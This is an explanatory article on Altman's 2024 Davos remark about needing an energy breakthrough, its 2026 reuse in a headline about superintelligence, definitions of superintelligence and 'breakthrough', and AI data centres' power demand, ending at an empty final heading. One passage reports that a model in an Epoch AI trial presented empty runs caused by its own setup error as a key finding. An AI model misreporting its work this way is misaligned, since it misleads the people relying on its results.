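# Altman's "no way to get there without a breakthrough": the remark, and whether superintelligence needs one

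## What Altman said in 2024, and how a 2026 headline presented it

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On 16 January 2024 the Bloomberg journalist Brad Stone interviewed him at Bloomberg House in Davos, Switzerland, during the annual meeting of the World Economic Forum. Speaking about the electricity that artificial intelligence (AI) will need, Altman said, "There's no way to get there without a breakthrough." He meant a breakthrough in energy, such as working fusion power or far cheaper solar power.

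On 20 August 2026, TechRadar's *Quote of the day by OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* repeated the sentence in a headline about the path to superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. The remark was more than two and a half years old and was about power supply, but someone who saw only the headline could easily think Altman had just admitted that AI research lacks some essential idea. Altman has spoken at other times about the separate question of whether AI also needs a new idea.

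His views on either subject carry weight mainly because of his position. According to the biographical note in Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI* (2024), he ran the startup accelerator Y Combinator from 2014 to 2019 and co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit research lab in 2015. He now buys computing power on a scale few others do, so he has reason to know what it requires and to want investors and governments to build more of it.

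### Why AI uses so much electricity

ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), as do rivals such as Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. An LLM is a mathematical function that takes in text and produces more text. Its behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set these by training the model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, adjusting the parameters slightly after each error. Later rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

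Once training ends, the parameters normally stay fixed and people start to use the model. Each prompt goes to a data center, which Lauren Leffer describes as a warehouse full of server stacks. The servers run the prompt through the parameters to produce a reply, which takes power, as do the fans and air conditioning that cool them. MIT's *Explained*, a guide to the environmental impact of generative AI, counts fine-tuning (further training of an existing model, usually for a narrower purpose) as another stage that consumes resources.

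Training a model is one very large job. Each reply uses little energy, but the replies add up. Kolbert's *The Obscene Energy Demands of A.I.* (*New Yorker*, 2024) cited an estimate that ChatGPT was answering some 200 million requests a day and using more than half a million kilowatt-hours to do so. That is roughly 2.5 watt-hours per request, and the daily total would supply about 17,000 American households at Kolbert's figure of 29 kilowatt-hours each. These numbers describe ChatGPT around the time of the Davos interview, when it was little more than a year old.

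"Compute" is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model, and the chips that do this calculation use electricity. *OpenAI’s Sam Altman is funding a green-energy moonshot* (Sloan, *Fortune*, 2024) reported that the most popular AI chips from Nvidia, the dominant supplier, drew about 1,000 watts each, about as much as a microwave oven. A million such chips at full load would draw about a billion watts, or one gigawatt (GW), not counting cooling.

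A gigawatt (GW) is a rate of energy use, like a speed, while a terawatt-hour (TWh) is an amount of energy, like a distance. One TWh equals 1,000 GW for one hour, and a plant that delivers 1 GW without interruption for a year produces 8.76 TWh. New York City uses about 10 GW in summer, according to Fortune (2025), and OpenAI's plans had reached 17 GW at the time. The two units are easy to confuse because companies tend to announce data centers in gigawatts, while forecasters tend to give annual demand in terawatt-hours.

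The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) also appears in accounts of the interview. It means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. AGI has long been OpenAI's declared goal.

### The interview in Davos

Bloomberg's own news report from the same day, *Altman Says We Still Don't Know How Much Energy AI Will Need* (Bloomberg Law, 2024), opened with Altman's view that AI's demand for electricity would require a breakthrough in clean generation. He agreed that AI is "going to need a lot more energy" and argued that this would force more investment in technologies that can supply it, "none of which are the ones that are burning carbon".

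The meaning of "there" in the sentence that later made the headline depends on what Altman said just before it. Bloomberg published a recording of the conversation, *OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anna Makanju Talk AI Expansion, US Politics*, but no full transcript seems to be available. The next best evidence comes from writers who quoted Altman at some length. Kolbert gives the preceding remark: "I think we still don't appreciate the energy needs of this technology." She then paraphrases the line as saying that he did not see how these needs could be met "without a breakthrough". Sloan quotes nearly the same preceding sentence and then the full line, with an ellipsis in place of a few words between them. In both accounts, "there" means a world in which AI has the energy it needs.

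Altman's next remarks support the same reading. He said "We need fusion," or else "radically cheaper solar plus storage", or something of that kind at "a scale that no one is really planning for". Jeffrey Dastin (2024), who covered the event for Reuters, also quotes him as saying, "It motivates us to go invest more in fusion."

According to Dastin, Altman saw a silver lining, because the energy sources he thought AI would have to rely on are also more climate-friendly. He also wished the world would embrace nuclear fission, the process used in existing nuclear plants. His enthusiasm for fusion was partly self-interested, because he had invested $375 million in the fusion company Helion Energy in 2021. That is a reason for caution about his forecast, but he was clearly talking about energy.

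Ben's Bites' *Key statements from OpenAI at WEF Davos*, a newsletter summary of the same interview, also paraphrases Altman as saying that meeting AI's energy requirements will take a breakthrough. It says he expects two important "currencies" in the future, intelligence (in the sense of compute) and energy, and that he predicted AGI would arrive soon and change the world less than people think. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-4 is just a preview*, also from Davos, quotes him placing AGI in the "reasonably close-ish future". These predictions make it unlikely that he believed AI research was stuck.

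The Decoder's report does link the energy remark to AGI, on the grounds that building AGI could take a great deal of power and so require a breakthrough in producing it. Altman may therefore have meant something slightly broader by "there" than Kolbert's paraphrase suggests, including the AI that the energy was for. Even then, the breakthrough he had in mind was in producing electricity.

Press coverage in early 2024 understood Altman to mean a breakthrough in energy. Reuters headlined its story *OpenAI CEO Altman says at Davos future AI depends on energy breakthrough* (2024). Popular Science's *Sam Altman* also had "energy breakthrough" in its headline, but it took its quotation from Reuters, so it adds little independent evidence. In *Nature*, Crawford's *Generative AI’s environmental costs are soaring — and mostly secret* (2024) treated the remark as an overdue admission that the industry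 is heading for an energy crisis. Her reading is much gloomier than Altman's, but she also understood him to be talking about energy.

### The TechRadar article

The 2026 article is a short opinion piece by the freelance journalist Keumars Afifi-Sabet. It belongs to a series of quotations from prominent people in technology, past and present, so its use of an old quotation is not unusual in itself. The headline quotes Altman's sentence and describes it as "a blunt reality check on the path to superintelligent AI". The subheading says that models keep improving on benchmarks (standardized tests of what they can do) but that "fundamental improvements may not come for a while". In the first paragraph, Afifi-Sabet writes that many people question whether LLMs are a coherent path to AI that rivals human intelligence.

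The article then gives the quotation, dates it to January 2024, and shifts to energy. Afifi-Sabet correctly places the remark at a Bloomberg event in Davos and explains that Altman was talking about energy production, so readers who get to the third paragraph have the right year and subject. He cites an International Energy Agency forecast that data centers will consume roughly 945 TWh in 2030, equivalent to a continuous 108 GW or so, nearly eleven times New York City's summer use.

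The headline omits the sentence about energy needs and doesn't mention power, so a reader who stops there can only take "there" to mean superintelligent AI. In a headline about AI, "breakthrough" most naturally suggests a discovery in AI. The subheading strengthens that impression by mentioning benchmarks and fundamental improvements, which are matters of research, as do the doubts about LLMs in the opening paragraph. The article first mentions fusion only after all of this.

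The body of the article also shortens the quotation, running "There's no way to get there without a breakthrough" straight into "It motivates us to go invest more in fusion". Reuters had printed these two sentences with "he said" between them. In Sloan's fuller version, the first sentence leads into the passage about fusion or cheap solar power with storage, so the shortened version makes Altman sound more committed to fusion alone than he was. The second sentence does show that he was talking about energy, but the headline leaves it out.

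The missing date matters because Altman was saying very different things in the summer of 2026. In a podcast released in late July he said "We're now, like, in the singularity", as reported in ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). By the singularity he meant the point at which AI can improve itself and progress becomes very fast. According to a Chinese summary of the same podcast, *奥尔特曼最新访谈* by 茄子 (2026), he listed chip manufacturing as the first physical limit on abundant AI and energy as the second, so energy no longer came first. Earlier in the year, at a summit in India, he had called the question of AI's energy use "fair" and urged a quick move to nuclear, wind or solar power, according to Fortune (2026). Wind and solar power are already in wide use, so he was asking for speed more than for invention. A reader who took the headline as fresh news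 would have thought Altman was expressing doubt less than a month after he announced the singularity.

### Energy as a limit on superintelligence

The headline can be read more charitably. Afifi-Sabet describes lack of power as one of the biggest bottlenecks in AI, preventing companies from scaling up and improving their models. He ends by arguing that without sites that have a power supply, AI's capabilities are unlikely to extend far beyond today's. If that is right, a shortage of electricity is also an obstacle to superintelligence, and Altman's remark about energy is relevant to superintelligence too.

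TechRadar was not the first to connect energy with superintelligence. Altman had done so himself in May 2023, when he said in an interview that to make the "most capable super intelligent system you can, you need high amounts of energy" (Fortune, 2023). In March 2024, Cuthbertson (2024) reported in the *Independent* on Altman's view that AI will need vast amounts of energy as it comes to surpass human intelligence. That story also included the Davos quotation, but it opened with the need for a near-limitless source of power, which made it clear that the breakthrough was in energy. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) named intelligence and energy as the two long-standing limits on human progress, much the same pair as his "currencies" at Davos, and wrote that humanity was close to building superintelligence.

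The argument assumes that better models depend on more compute, that more compute means more electricity even after gains in efficiency, and that existing power sources can't supply the additional electricity. Afifi-Sabet himself weakens the case a little when he notes that energy is only one cause of the delays to new data centers, along with memory, optical parts and the connections between chips. Altman's 2023 remark also concerns only the biggest and most capable system anyone could build, and leaves open how much energy a more modest superintelligence would need.

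Even on the charitable reading, Altman's remark does not support the subheading or the first paragraph, which question whether LLMs are the right path. In Davos he was talking about power. If LLMs are the wrong path, a new power source would only let companies run more of them. And power can only be what holds AI back if the present method still has room to improve, since otherwise more electricity would not help much. AI could face both problems, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

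## What counts as superintelligence, and what counts as a breakthrough

Many readers took TechRadar's headline to mean that superintelligence needs a breakthrough, but neither "superintelligence" nor "breakthrough" has an agreed meaning. If the bar for superintelligence is low enough, today's systems may already be close to it. The claim can also never turn out false if "breakthrough" is defined loosely enough.

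### Definitions of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. It could take any physical form, even a network of computers, and need not be conscious. Companies and the scientific community can do things that no individual can, but Bostrom argued that they don't qualify because they are not intellects and do much worse than a single brain in many fields, such as holding a real-time conversation. In his 2014 book on the subject, which Time quotes, he similarly defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every area that matters.

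Under either wording, a superintelligence has to be much better than people at almost everything. A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, because it is better only at chess. The bar for AGI is lower in both margin and breadth. OpenAI's long-standing definition is an autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", so a system could qualify by being slightly better than people at a little over half of that work. Time also describes a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that tied AGI to $100 billion in profits, which has little to do with intelligence. Altman himself has called AGI "a very sloppy term", and in December 2024 he predicted "a long continuation" between AGI and superintelligence.

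Altman's tests for superintelligence are more concrete than Bostrom's. In August 2025 the interviewer Cleo Abram asked him how people would know they had reached it. According to the transcript in The Singju Post's *Sam Altman Shows Me GPT 5… And What’s Next* (2025), he described a single system that did better AI research than OpenAI's whole research team and could "do a better job running OpenAI than I could". He told the economist Tyler Cowen (2025), in *My excellent Conversation with Sam Altman*, that an AI should eventually run "the whole thing", and that working backwards from there was a useful thought experiment.

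This test is harder than Bostrom's in one respect, because the system must beat an organization, not just the best individual. It is also much narrower, since an AI could pass it and still be a mediocre doctor. By February 2026 Altman had softened the test a little. Angelo (2026) quotes him telling a summit in New Delhi that superintelligence would "at some point on its development curve" make a better chief executive than "any executive, certainly me". Under that wording, an early superintelligence might not yet be able to run a company.

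He has also proposed tests based on scientific discovery. At Cambridge in November 2023, he said, "If superintelligence can't discover novel physics, I don't think it's a superintelligence," according to the Hermiston Herald's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says that ChatGPT is not the way to* (2023). That makes discovering new physics necessary for superintelligence, but not sufficient. In the New Delhi speech, according to Outlook Business, he said that AI systems could already "derive novel results in theoretical physics", but he spoke of superintelligence as still to come.

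Working out a new consequence of a known theory is also very different from finding a new law of nature. Altman told Abram that major progress in science would probably require new instruments and experiments, however hard an AI thinks about existing data. In 2025 he gave the newspaper *Die Welt* a version that *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) repeats: "scientific discoveries that humans cannot make on their own". It is hard to see how anyone would check this, because when an AI solves an open problem, we learn only that people hadn't solved it yet.

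OpenAI has since suggested a numerical scale. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people, with perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next token (a word or piece of a word) as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Researchers often use its logarithm, called log-perplexity or loss. OpenAI describes perplexity as its "closest approximation of model IQ", but the proposal gives no figure for the first limit. Without a threshold, researchers can use the scale to rank models but not to determine whether any of them is superintelligent.

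### How one system can pass one test and fail another

These differences matter because current models' abilities are so uneven. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, solved two open problems in theoretical physics. On a generous reading, that meets Altman's physics condition. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that when the research group Epoch AI gave the same model and five others some of the work its own staff do, none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

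In an earlier round of the same project, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a small pilot experiment on other AI models. It gave them too little room to answer, and 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented the empty runs as a key finding about those models' abilities. Another leading model, Fable 5.1, had plenty of examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. Yet OpenAI's systems proved famous open theorems in 2026, and Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's index of mathematical ability, according to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

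Epoch's tasks come from one small organization. They also lean toward what is still hard for models, because Epoch's staff dropped a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do. Running OpenAI also doesn't require making tidy charts. But Altman's test includes deciding which experiments to run, and an AI that mistakes its own setup error for a discovery isn't ready to replace a research team.

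The business professor Ethan Mollick, whom Mowshowitz cites, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". Jaggedness is a minor problem for a definition of AGI that requires only "most" work, but a serious one for Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, under which a system's weakest fields determine whether it qualifies. Two people may therefore agree about every test result and disagree about how close present methods are to superintelligence only because they define it differently.

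### Jumps, new principles and small gains

"Breakthrough" can mean a sudden jump in performance, a new principle, or a large improvement built up from many small ones.

Jumps are the easiest of these to measure. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for them in the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group later expanded, measures a jump by how many years early the new level arrived:

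size of jump = (new level − old level) ÷ past progress per year − years since the old level

Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago, had been gaining 2 units a year, and now stands at 800. At the old pace that gain would have taken 100 years, but it took five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large. AI Impacts (2019) explains in its notes on method that a technology scores zero if it stands still for a century and then returns to its old trend all at once.

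Nuclear weapons brought a jump of about 7,000 years of progress in energy released per weight of explosive. Penicillin caused no jump of more than ten years in US deaths from syphilis. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that helped start the current boom in neural networks, also caused no jump of more than ten years when AI Impacts compared its error rate with those from the two previous years of the same competition. Most people would call penicillin and AlexNet breakthroughs, so the measure leaves out much of what the word normally covers.

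The score also depends on the analyst's choices. Nuclear weapons were not clearly an advance in explosive power per dollar. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships shows eleven jumps when compared with a linear or exponential trend, but none when compared with a curve that steepens faster. Some inventions mainly change the rate of later progress. After the printing press, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43. In AI, a test can go from very hard to nearly solved in a year or two, so ten years of progress at the previous rate is an enormous amount. A jump equal to three years of progress would transform the field but would not count as even moderate.

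Large jumps are uncommon. AI Impacts chose 38 trends because they seemed likely to contain such jumps, and even in those, large, clear-cut jumps made up only 14% of total progress on average.

A new principle is a different way of doing the job, whether or not it does the job better at first. A working fusion plant would use a new principle even if its electricity cost more than coal power. But almost every new principle builds on earlier ideas, so people can argue about how new it is.

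The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and nearly all LLMs now use, is a good example. Earlier language models mostly processed text in order, one word after another. A transformer processes a whole passage at once and calculates how much each word bears on every other, a technique called attention. Researchers had been adding attention to the older networks for several years, and the new step was to drop the word-by-word processing. The first gains, on translation tests, were useful but not spectacular. The change also let many chips work on the text in parallel, which mattered more because it made training much larger models worthwhile. The transformer was a new principle, with some qualification, and like the printing press it mattered mostly because it sped up later progress.

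Reasoning models are closer to the reverse. These are LLMs trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released its first, o1, in September 2024. Both reinforcement learning and step-by-step answers were already familiar, but scores on competition mathematics rose sharply, while everyday writing improved much less. In the Abram interview, Altman described the gains in mathematics as a steady path. He said OpenAI's models had gone in about a year from problems that take a professional a few minutes to ones that take an hour and a half, and that a significant new theorem might take a thousand hours. Whether reasoning models were a jump depends partly on whether one looks at test scores or at how long the problems take people to solve.

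Solar power became much cheaper without a dramatic jump and, for the most part, without a new principle. Silicon cells date from the 1950s, and the price of solar panels has fallen by more than 99% since the mid-1970s. It fell by roughly a fifth each time the world's total solar capacity doubled, as manufacturers made cells more efficient, used less silicon and built bigger factories. In Davos, Altman counted radically cheaper solar power as a breakthrough, so by his standard decades of small gains can add up to one.

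It makes sense to define "breakthrough" differently for the two claims. An energy breakthrough is a new or radically cheaper source of electricity, however it comes about, since AI companies care about how much power they can get and what it costs. An algorithmic breakthrough is a new idea in how AI is built or trained that yields a large gain that scaling the old method (using more compute and data) would not have given at feasible cost. Small refinements don't count, because the dispute is about whether scaling is enough without new ideas. The transformer probably qualifies. Reasoning models are a borderline case, since nobody knows exactly what it would have cost to get the same results from pretraining alone, which means training the model further to predict text.

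### Three claims behind "needs a breakthrough"

Even with both terms fixed, "superintelligence needs a breakthrough" can mean three things:

- It is impossible without one.
- It would take too long or cost too much without one.
- It would come sooner with one.

People often wrongly treat evidence for the last of these claims as evidence for the first. AI Impacts counts the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, as a jump of 351 years in how fast a military load could cross the ocean. Flight got people across sooner, but they didn't need an airplane to cross, since ships had been doing it for centuries. A ship was too slow for a traveler who had to be in New York the next day, but fine for an emigrant with a week to spare. The middle claim therefore can't be settled until someone names a deadline or a budget.

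The same goes for AI. Suppose a new training method reaches a given level of ability with a tenth of the compute. If the old method would have cost $10 billion and the new one costs $1 billion, the new method saves money and probably time, but a rich company could have managed without it. If the figures are $5 trillion and $500 billion, the old method is out of reach in practice. Even then, the goal was possible in principle without the new method. Showing that it was impossible would require evidence of a ceiling, such as errors that stop falling however much compute developers add.

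Altman's "no way to get there" is worded as a claim of impossibility. For electricity, it makes more sense as a claim about time, cost and carbon, because companies can always build more power plants of existing kinds.

### The hindsight problem

Suppose someone builds a superintelligence in 2032. There will have been plenty of new ideas in the years before, and people will be able to call the most important one the breakthrough. If any sufficiently large advance counts as a breakthrough in hindsight, the claim that superintelligence needs one can't be false, so it gives no information about what will happen.

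Altman said "We need another breakthrough" in his Cambridge talk of November 2023, according to the Hermiston Herald, and OpenAI released o1 ten months later. One person can say that reasoning models were the breakthrough and that Altman was right. Another can say that they only scaled up known techniques, so he was wrong to think AI needed anything more. A third can say that the breakthrough still hasn't come. We can't tell from the evidence who is right, because Altman didn't specify what would count as a breakthrough. The opposite claim, that scaling is enough, has the same weakness if its supporters count every new idea as part of scaling.

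The way around this is to fix the terms in advance. A testable version might be, "By the end of 2030, no LLM that developers train with the methods of December 2026, for less than $100 billion, will meet Epoch's employee standard on every task." A single such model that met the standard would refute the claim. Meeting it would not amount to superintelligence, but a model that failed to meet it could hardly be far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. People would still argue over which changes make a method new. Even AI Impacts, which used arithmetic, had to judge subjectively whether each jump was a clear break from the trend, and it chose many of its measures knowing which inventions had become famous.

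## Does AI's growth need an energy breakthrough?

Altman's argument at Davos had three steps:

1. Future AI will need far more electricity than anyone is planning for.
2. Existing sources can't supply it.
3. AI's growth therefore needs an energy breakthrough.

Nearly three years later, the growth Altman expected is well under way, but AI companies are powering it with gas turbines, old reactors, solar farms and the grid. Whether that proves him wrong depends on how far ahead he was looking and how much carbon emission one is willing to accept.

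### How much electricity data centers will use

The forecast that TechRadar cited from the International Energy Agency (IEA) was 945 TWh in 2030. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, that is

945 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 0.108 TWh per hour, or 108 GW.

The generating capacity behind this has to be larger, because demand has peaks and power plants break down.

The forecast dates from April 2025 and has hardly changed since. In *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), the IEA estimates that data centers used 485 TWh in 2025, an average of 55 GW, and will use about 950 TWh in 2030. Both figures include centers that do ordinary work such as cloud storage and video streaming. The IEA expects most of the growth to come from centers designed for AI, with their electricity use more than tripling to about 465 TWh.

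The growth in data centers' electricity use is small on a world scale. According to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*, the IEA expects world consumption to rise from 28,200 TWh in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030, or about 1,100 TWh a year. Data centers would add about 93 TWh a year, a little over 8% of that increase, and would account for just under 3% of world electricity use in 2030.

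The world is also building new power plants quickly. The International Renewable Energy Agency counted about 452 GW of new solar capacity in 2024. Panels average perhaps 15% of their rated power once nights and cloudy days are included, so those installations deliver around 68 GW. Data centers' average demand will grow by about 53 GW in the five years to 2030. The solar panels installed in one year therefore generate more electricity than five years of data-center growth will require, though not always when data centers need it, and many other customers want it too.

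Data centers used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, but the IEA found that they used 20–30% in some of the states and cities where they cluster. In Alberta, Canada, developers asked to connect 16 GW of data centers, more than the province's peak demand, so the grid operator temporarily capped connections at 1.2 GW. In Texas, connection requests from large users, mostly data centers, rose from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026. The state's record peak demand is 85 GW. In Britain, the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) says 140 proposed data centers could need 50 GW, 5 GW above the country's present peak.

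Developers won't build all of this. Some requests are speculative, and the IEA warns that project pipelines are a poor guide to future demand. People in the industry have overestimated demand before. In April 2024 an executive at the chip designer Arm said that AI could consume a quarter of all US power by the end of the decade (Fortune, 2024). That would be over 1,000 TWh, which is more than the IEA now expects all the world's data centers to use.

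The case for Altman's first step gets stronger after 2030. Electricity use by AI-focused data centers rose by 50% in 2025. If it kept growing at that rate from about 150 TWh, it would reach roughly 8,600 TWh in 2035, nearly a third of the electricity the world used in 2025. The IEA's central forecast implies growth of only about 25% a year up to 2030. The agency is much less sure about later years, and it thinks demand could be higher than expected as today's shortages ease. If 50% growth lasted ten years, Altman would be right that nobody is planning for it, but a shortage of money or chips could slow that growth first.

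### Training runs and OpenAI's plans

A forecast of world demand is little help in estimating how much power one company needs in one place. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organization, estimated in August 2025 that the largest single training run would draw 4 to 16 GW by 2030. Training compute had been growing four- to fivefold a year. After they allowed for more efficient chips and for longer runs, which spread the same calculation over more days, the power requirement was still more than doubling each year. A run that draws 100 megawatts (MW) in 2025 and grows 2.2-fold a year would draw about 5 GW in 2030.

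This extrapolation assumes that developers will keep spending more on each run. The IEA reports that the balance of AI's energy use has already shifted "decisively from training to inference", meaning the everyday use of finished models. Developers can also split a run among several sites, so no single grid has to supply all the power. A run that drew 10 GW for 100 days would use 24 TWh, only about 2.5% of what the IEA expects data centers to use in 2030, but it is hard to get that much power to a few places at once.

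OpenAI began asking for power on this scale in 2024. *OpenAI reportedly wants to build 5-gigawatt data centers* (Meyer, 2024) describes its request for US government support for 5 GW sites, each using about the output of five nuclear reactors. Joe Dominguez, who runs the power company Constellation Energy, had heard that Altman wanted five to seven of them. "I don't believe it's feasible as an engineer," Dominguez said, and added that it was certainly impossible on OpenAI's timetable.

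The idea looks less absurd now. For its April 2026 report, the IEA used satellite images to track 21 large AI data centers in the United States with planned capacities of 600 MW to 5 GW. Developers had tripled the sites' combined completed capacity in 18 months, to more than 6 GW. By November the agency was tracking 93 such sites, and 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026), a Chinese press report on the agency's *World Energy Outlook*, puts their combined demand at 50 GW. Still, the 21 American sites averaged only about 0.3 GW of completed capacity each, far below 5 GW, so Dominguez may still be right about the timetable.

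OpenAI's planned capacity has grown faster than its sites. The plans totaled 17 GW in September 2025, and in late October Altman said the company had committed to a little over 30 GW, at a cost of about $1.4 trillion. At full load all year, 30 GW would use 263 TWh, more than a quarter of the IEA's forecast for all data centers in 2030. OpenAI's actual computing capacity in 2025 was about 1.9 GW, according to its finance chief, Sarah Friar. The company has good reason to announce big numbers, since they help it secure chips and financing. Meyer recalls that Altman reportedly sought as much as $7 trillion for chips and power early in 2024, before reducing that to hundreds of billions.

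### Energy per query

Demand is growing despite large gains in efficiency. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Leading AI chips do 30–40% more calculation per watt each year. Better software has contributed even more, halving the compute needed to reach a given level of language ability about every eight months. Google reported that the energy per Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025.

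Companies have also begun to publish figures for single queries. Google puts the median Gemini text prompt at 0.24 watt-hours. Altman's figure for ChatGPT is 0.34 watt-hours, roughly what an oven uses in a second. *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) notes that his figure dates from June 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5. Microsoft Research independently estimated the same figure for large models. The estimate for early 2024 that Kolbert cited works out at about 2.5 watt-hours, though the methods differ too much for an exact comparison.

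At these rates, chatting with an AI uses very little of the world's electricity. The IEA works through an example with 10 billion queries a day, about four times ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, and a generous 1 watt-hour each:

10 billion × 1 watt-hour × 365 days ≈ 3.6 TWh a year.

That's less than 1% of what data centers used in 2025.

But people no longer use AI only for short answers. An agent, which plans and carries out a task in many steps, calls the model repeatedly and may reason at length each time. For one mid-sized open model, the IEA estimates that a simple text reply uses 0.05 watt-hours and an agent's task with reasoning uses about 50, a thousand times as much. The higher figure is a rough estimate for a task with four to six calls, and both figures count only the energy used by the main chips. If all 10 billion daily queries became agent tasks like this, they would use about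 180 TWh a year, more than a third of data centers' total consumption in 2025.

Cheaper AI also encourages people to use more of it. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in the 19th century that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. The large AI providers reported that their active users tripled and their revenue grew fivefold in a year. The electricity consumption of AI data centers rose by half in 2025, so use has so far grown faster than efficiency.

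It isn't clear what the planned capacity is for. As the IEA points out, text queries can't account for tens of gigawatts per company, and none of the companies that publish a figure per query has said how it will divide its future capacity among training, video, agents and everything else. Altman could be right about demand for reasons outsiders can't check.

### What has powered AI since 2024

Altman's second step, that existing sources can't supply the electricity, has done badly so far. No data center runs on fusion. Most take their power from the grid, and the exceptions use machines that engineers already knew how to build. The largest site to have relied mainly on its own generators is in Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI trains its models. The IEA describes that project and several agreements for other kinds of supply:

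| Supply | Where, or with whom | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onsite gas turbines | Tennessee | More than 400 MW | In use from 2024; scaled down after a 150 MW grid connection arrived |
| Working nuclear plant | Amazon, from Susquehanna in Pennsylvania | Up to 1,920 MW | Contract signed in 2025 |
| Restarted reactor | Microsoft, from Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania | 835 MW | Restart planned for 2027 |
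| New geothermal plants | Google, from Ormat | Up to 150 MW | Contract signed in 2026 |
| New small reactors | Meta, from Oklo | Up to 1,200 MW | Planned; the industry's first small reactors are due around 2030 |

OpenAI's own flagship complex at Abilene, Texas, draws on the grid and has a gas plant of roughly 360 MW on site.

Solar power mostly reaches AI through contracts. Technology companies sign agreements to buy the output of solar and wind farms that feed the grid, and in 2025 they accounted for about 40% of all such corporate deals worldwide. The contracted output equals almost half of data centers' consumption, but purchases are usually matched to consumption over a whole year, so a company can buy enough solar power to cover its total use and still run its servers on gas at night.

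Batteries can close some of that gap. Google has agreed with the utility Xcel Energy to support a data center in Minnesota with 1,400 MW of wind, 200 MW of solar and a 300 MW battery that can run for 100 hours. AI data centers need some batteries whatever their power source, because thousands of chips start and stop calculating together. This can make a site's demand swing by tens of megawatts in less than a second, much too fast for a gas turbine to follow.

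The IEA forecasts that in 2030 renewables will generate about 360 TWh for data centers and gas about 340 TWh, more than double gas's present output for them. Coal, mainly in China, would supply about 20% of the total, and nuclear power nearly 120 TWh. The total is slightly more than 1,000 TWh, including electricity lost before it reaches the data centers. Supply would thus double in five years without any new kind of power source. The small reactors in the companies' plans also use ordinary fission, and they would contribute very little by 2030. Developers had announced 45 GW of them for data centers by January 2026, but the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes the agreements as conditional.

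### Why power is still hard to get

If there are enough energy sources, AI companies' problem with power is mostly one of timing. A developer can build a data center in one to two years, but according to the IEA, a new transformer takes two to three years to arrive and a gas turbine about five, while a grid connection can take five to ten years in many places. Turbine makers can produce 50–60 GW a year, and customers in the United States alone ordered about 54 GW in 2025. Data centers drove only part of that demand. About 10% of the US orders were for powering them directly, although utilities ordered more in states where data centers are multiplying.

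Generating power on site avoids the wait for a grid connection, but it brings other delays and costs. A turbine is out of service 5–15% of the year, so a 1 GW data center needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines to be as reliable as the grid. The site also needs a gas pipeline and permits. Developers have plans for more than 100 GW of onsite gas plants worldwide, but when the IEA checked satellite images of half that capacity in February 2026, work had not begun on three-quarters of that half. The agency expects 15–27 GW of onsite gas to be powering data centers by 2030.

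Local opposition can also stop a project. In the second quarter of 2025, it blocked or delayed 20 American data centers worth $98 billion.

A fusion plant would still face most of these obstacles. It would need transformers, permits and, unless it stood next to the data center, a connection to the same crowded grid. A compact, clean plant could stand next to the data center, and neighbors might accept it more readily than a row of gas turbines. Small fission reactors are attractive largely for the same reasons. But such plants would help only once manufacturers could build them faster than they now build gas turbines.

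Fast memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, is also in short supply. Analysts cited by the IEA think memory makers can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. Unlimited free electricity would not raise that figure. Altman now describes the problem similarly. In an interview released three days after TechRadar's article, and translated into Chinese in 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman：我们高估了AI改变世界的速度* (2026), he called the expansion of compute a complex supply-chain problem involving custom chips, chip factories, server racks, power systems, financing and policy.

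### Whether a breakthrough is necessary

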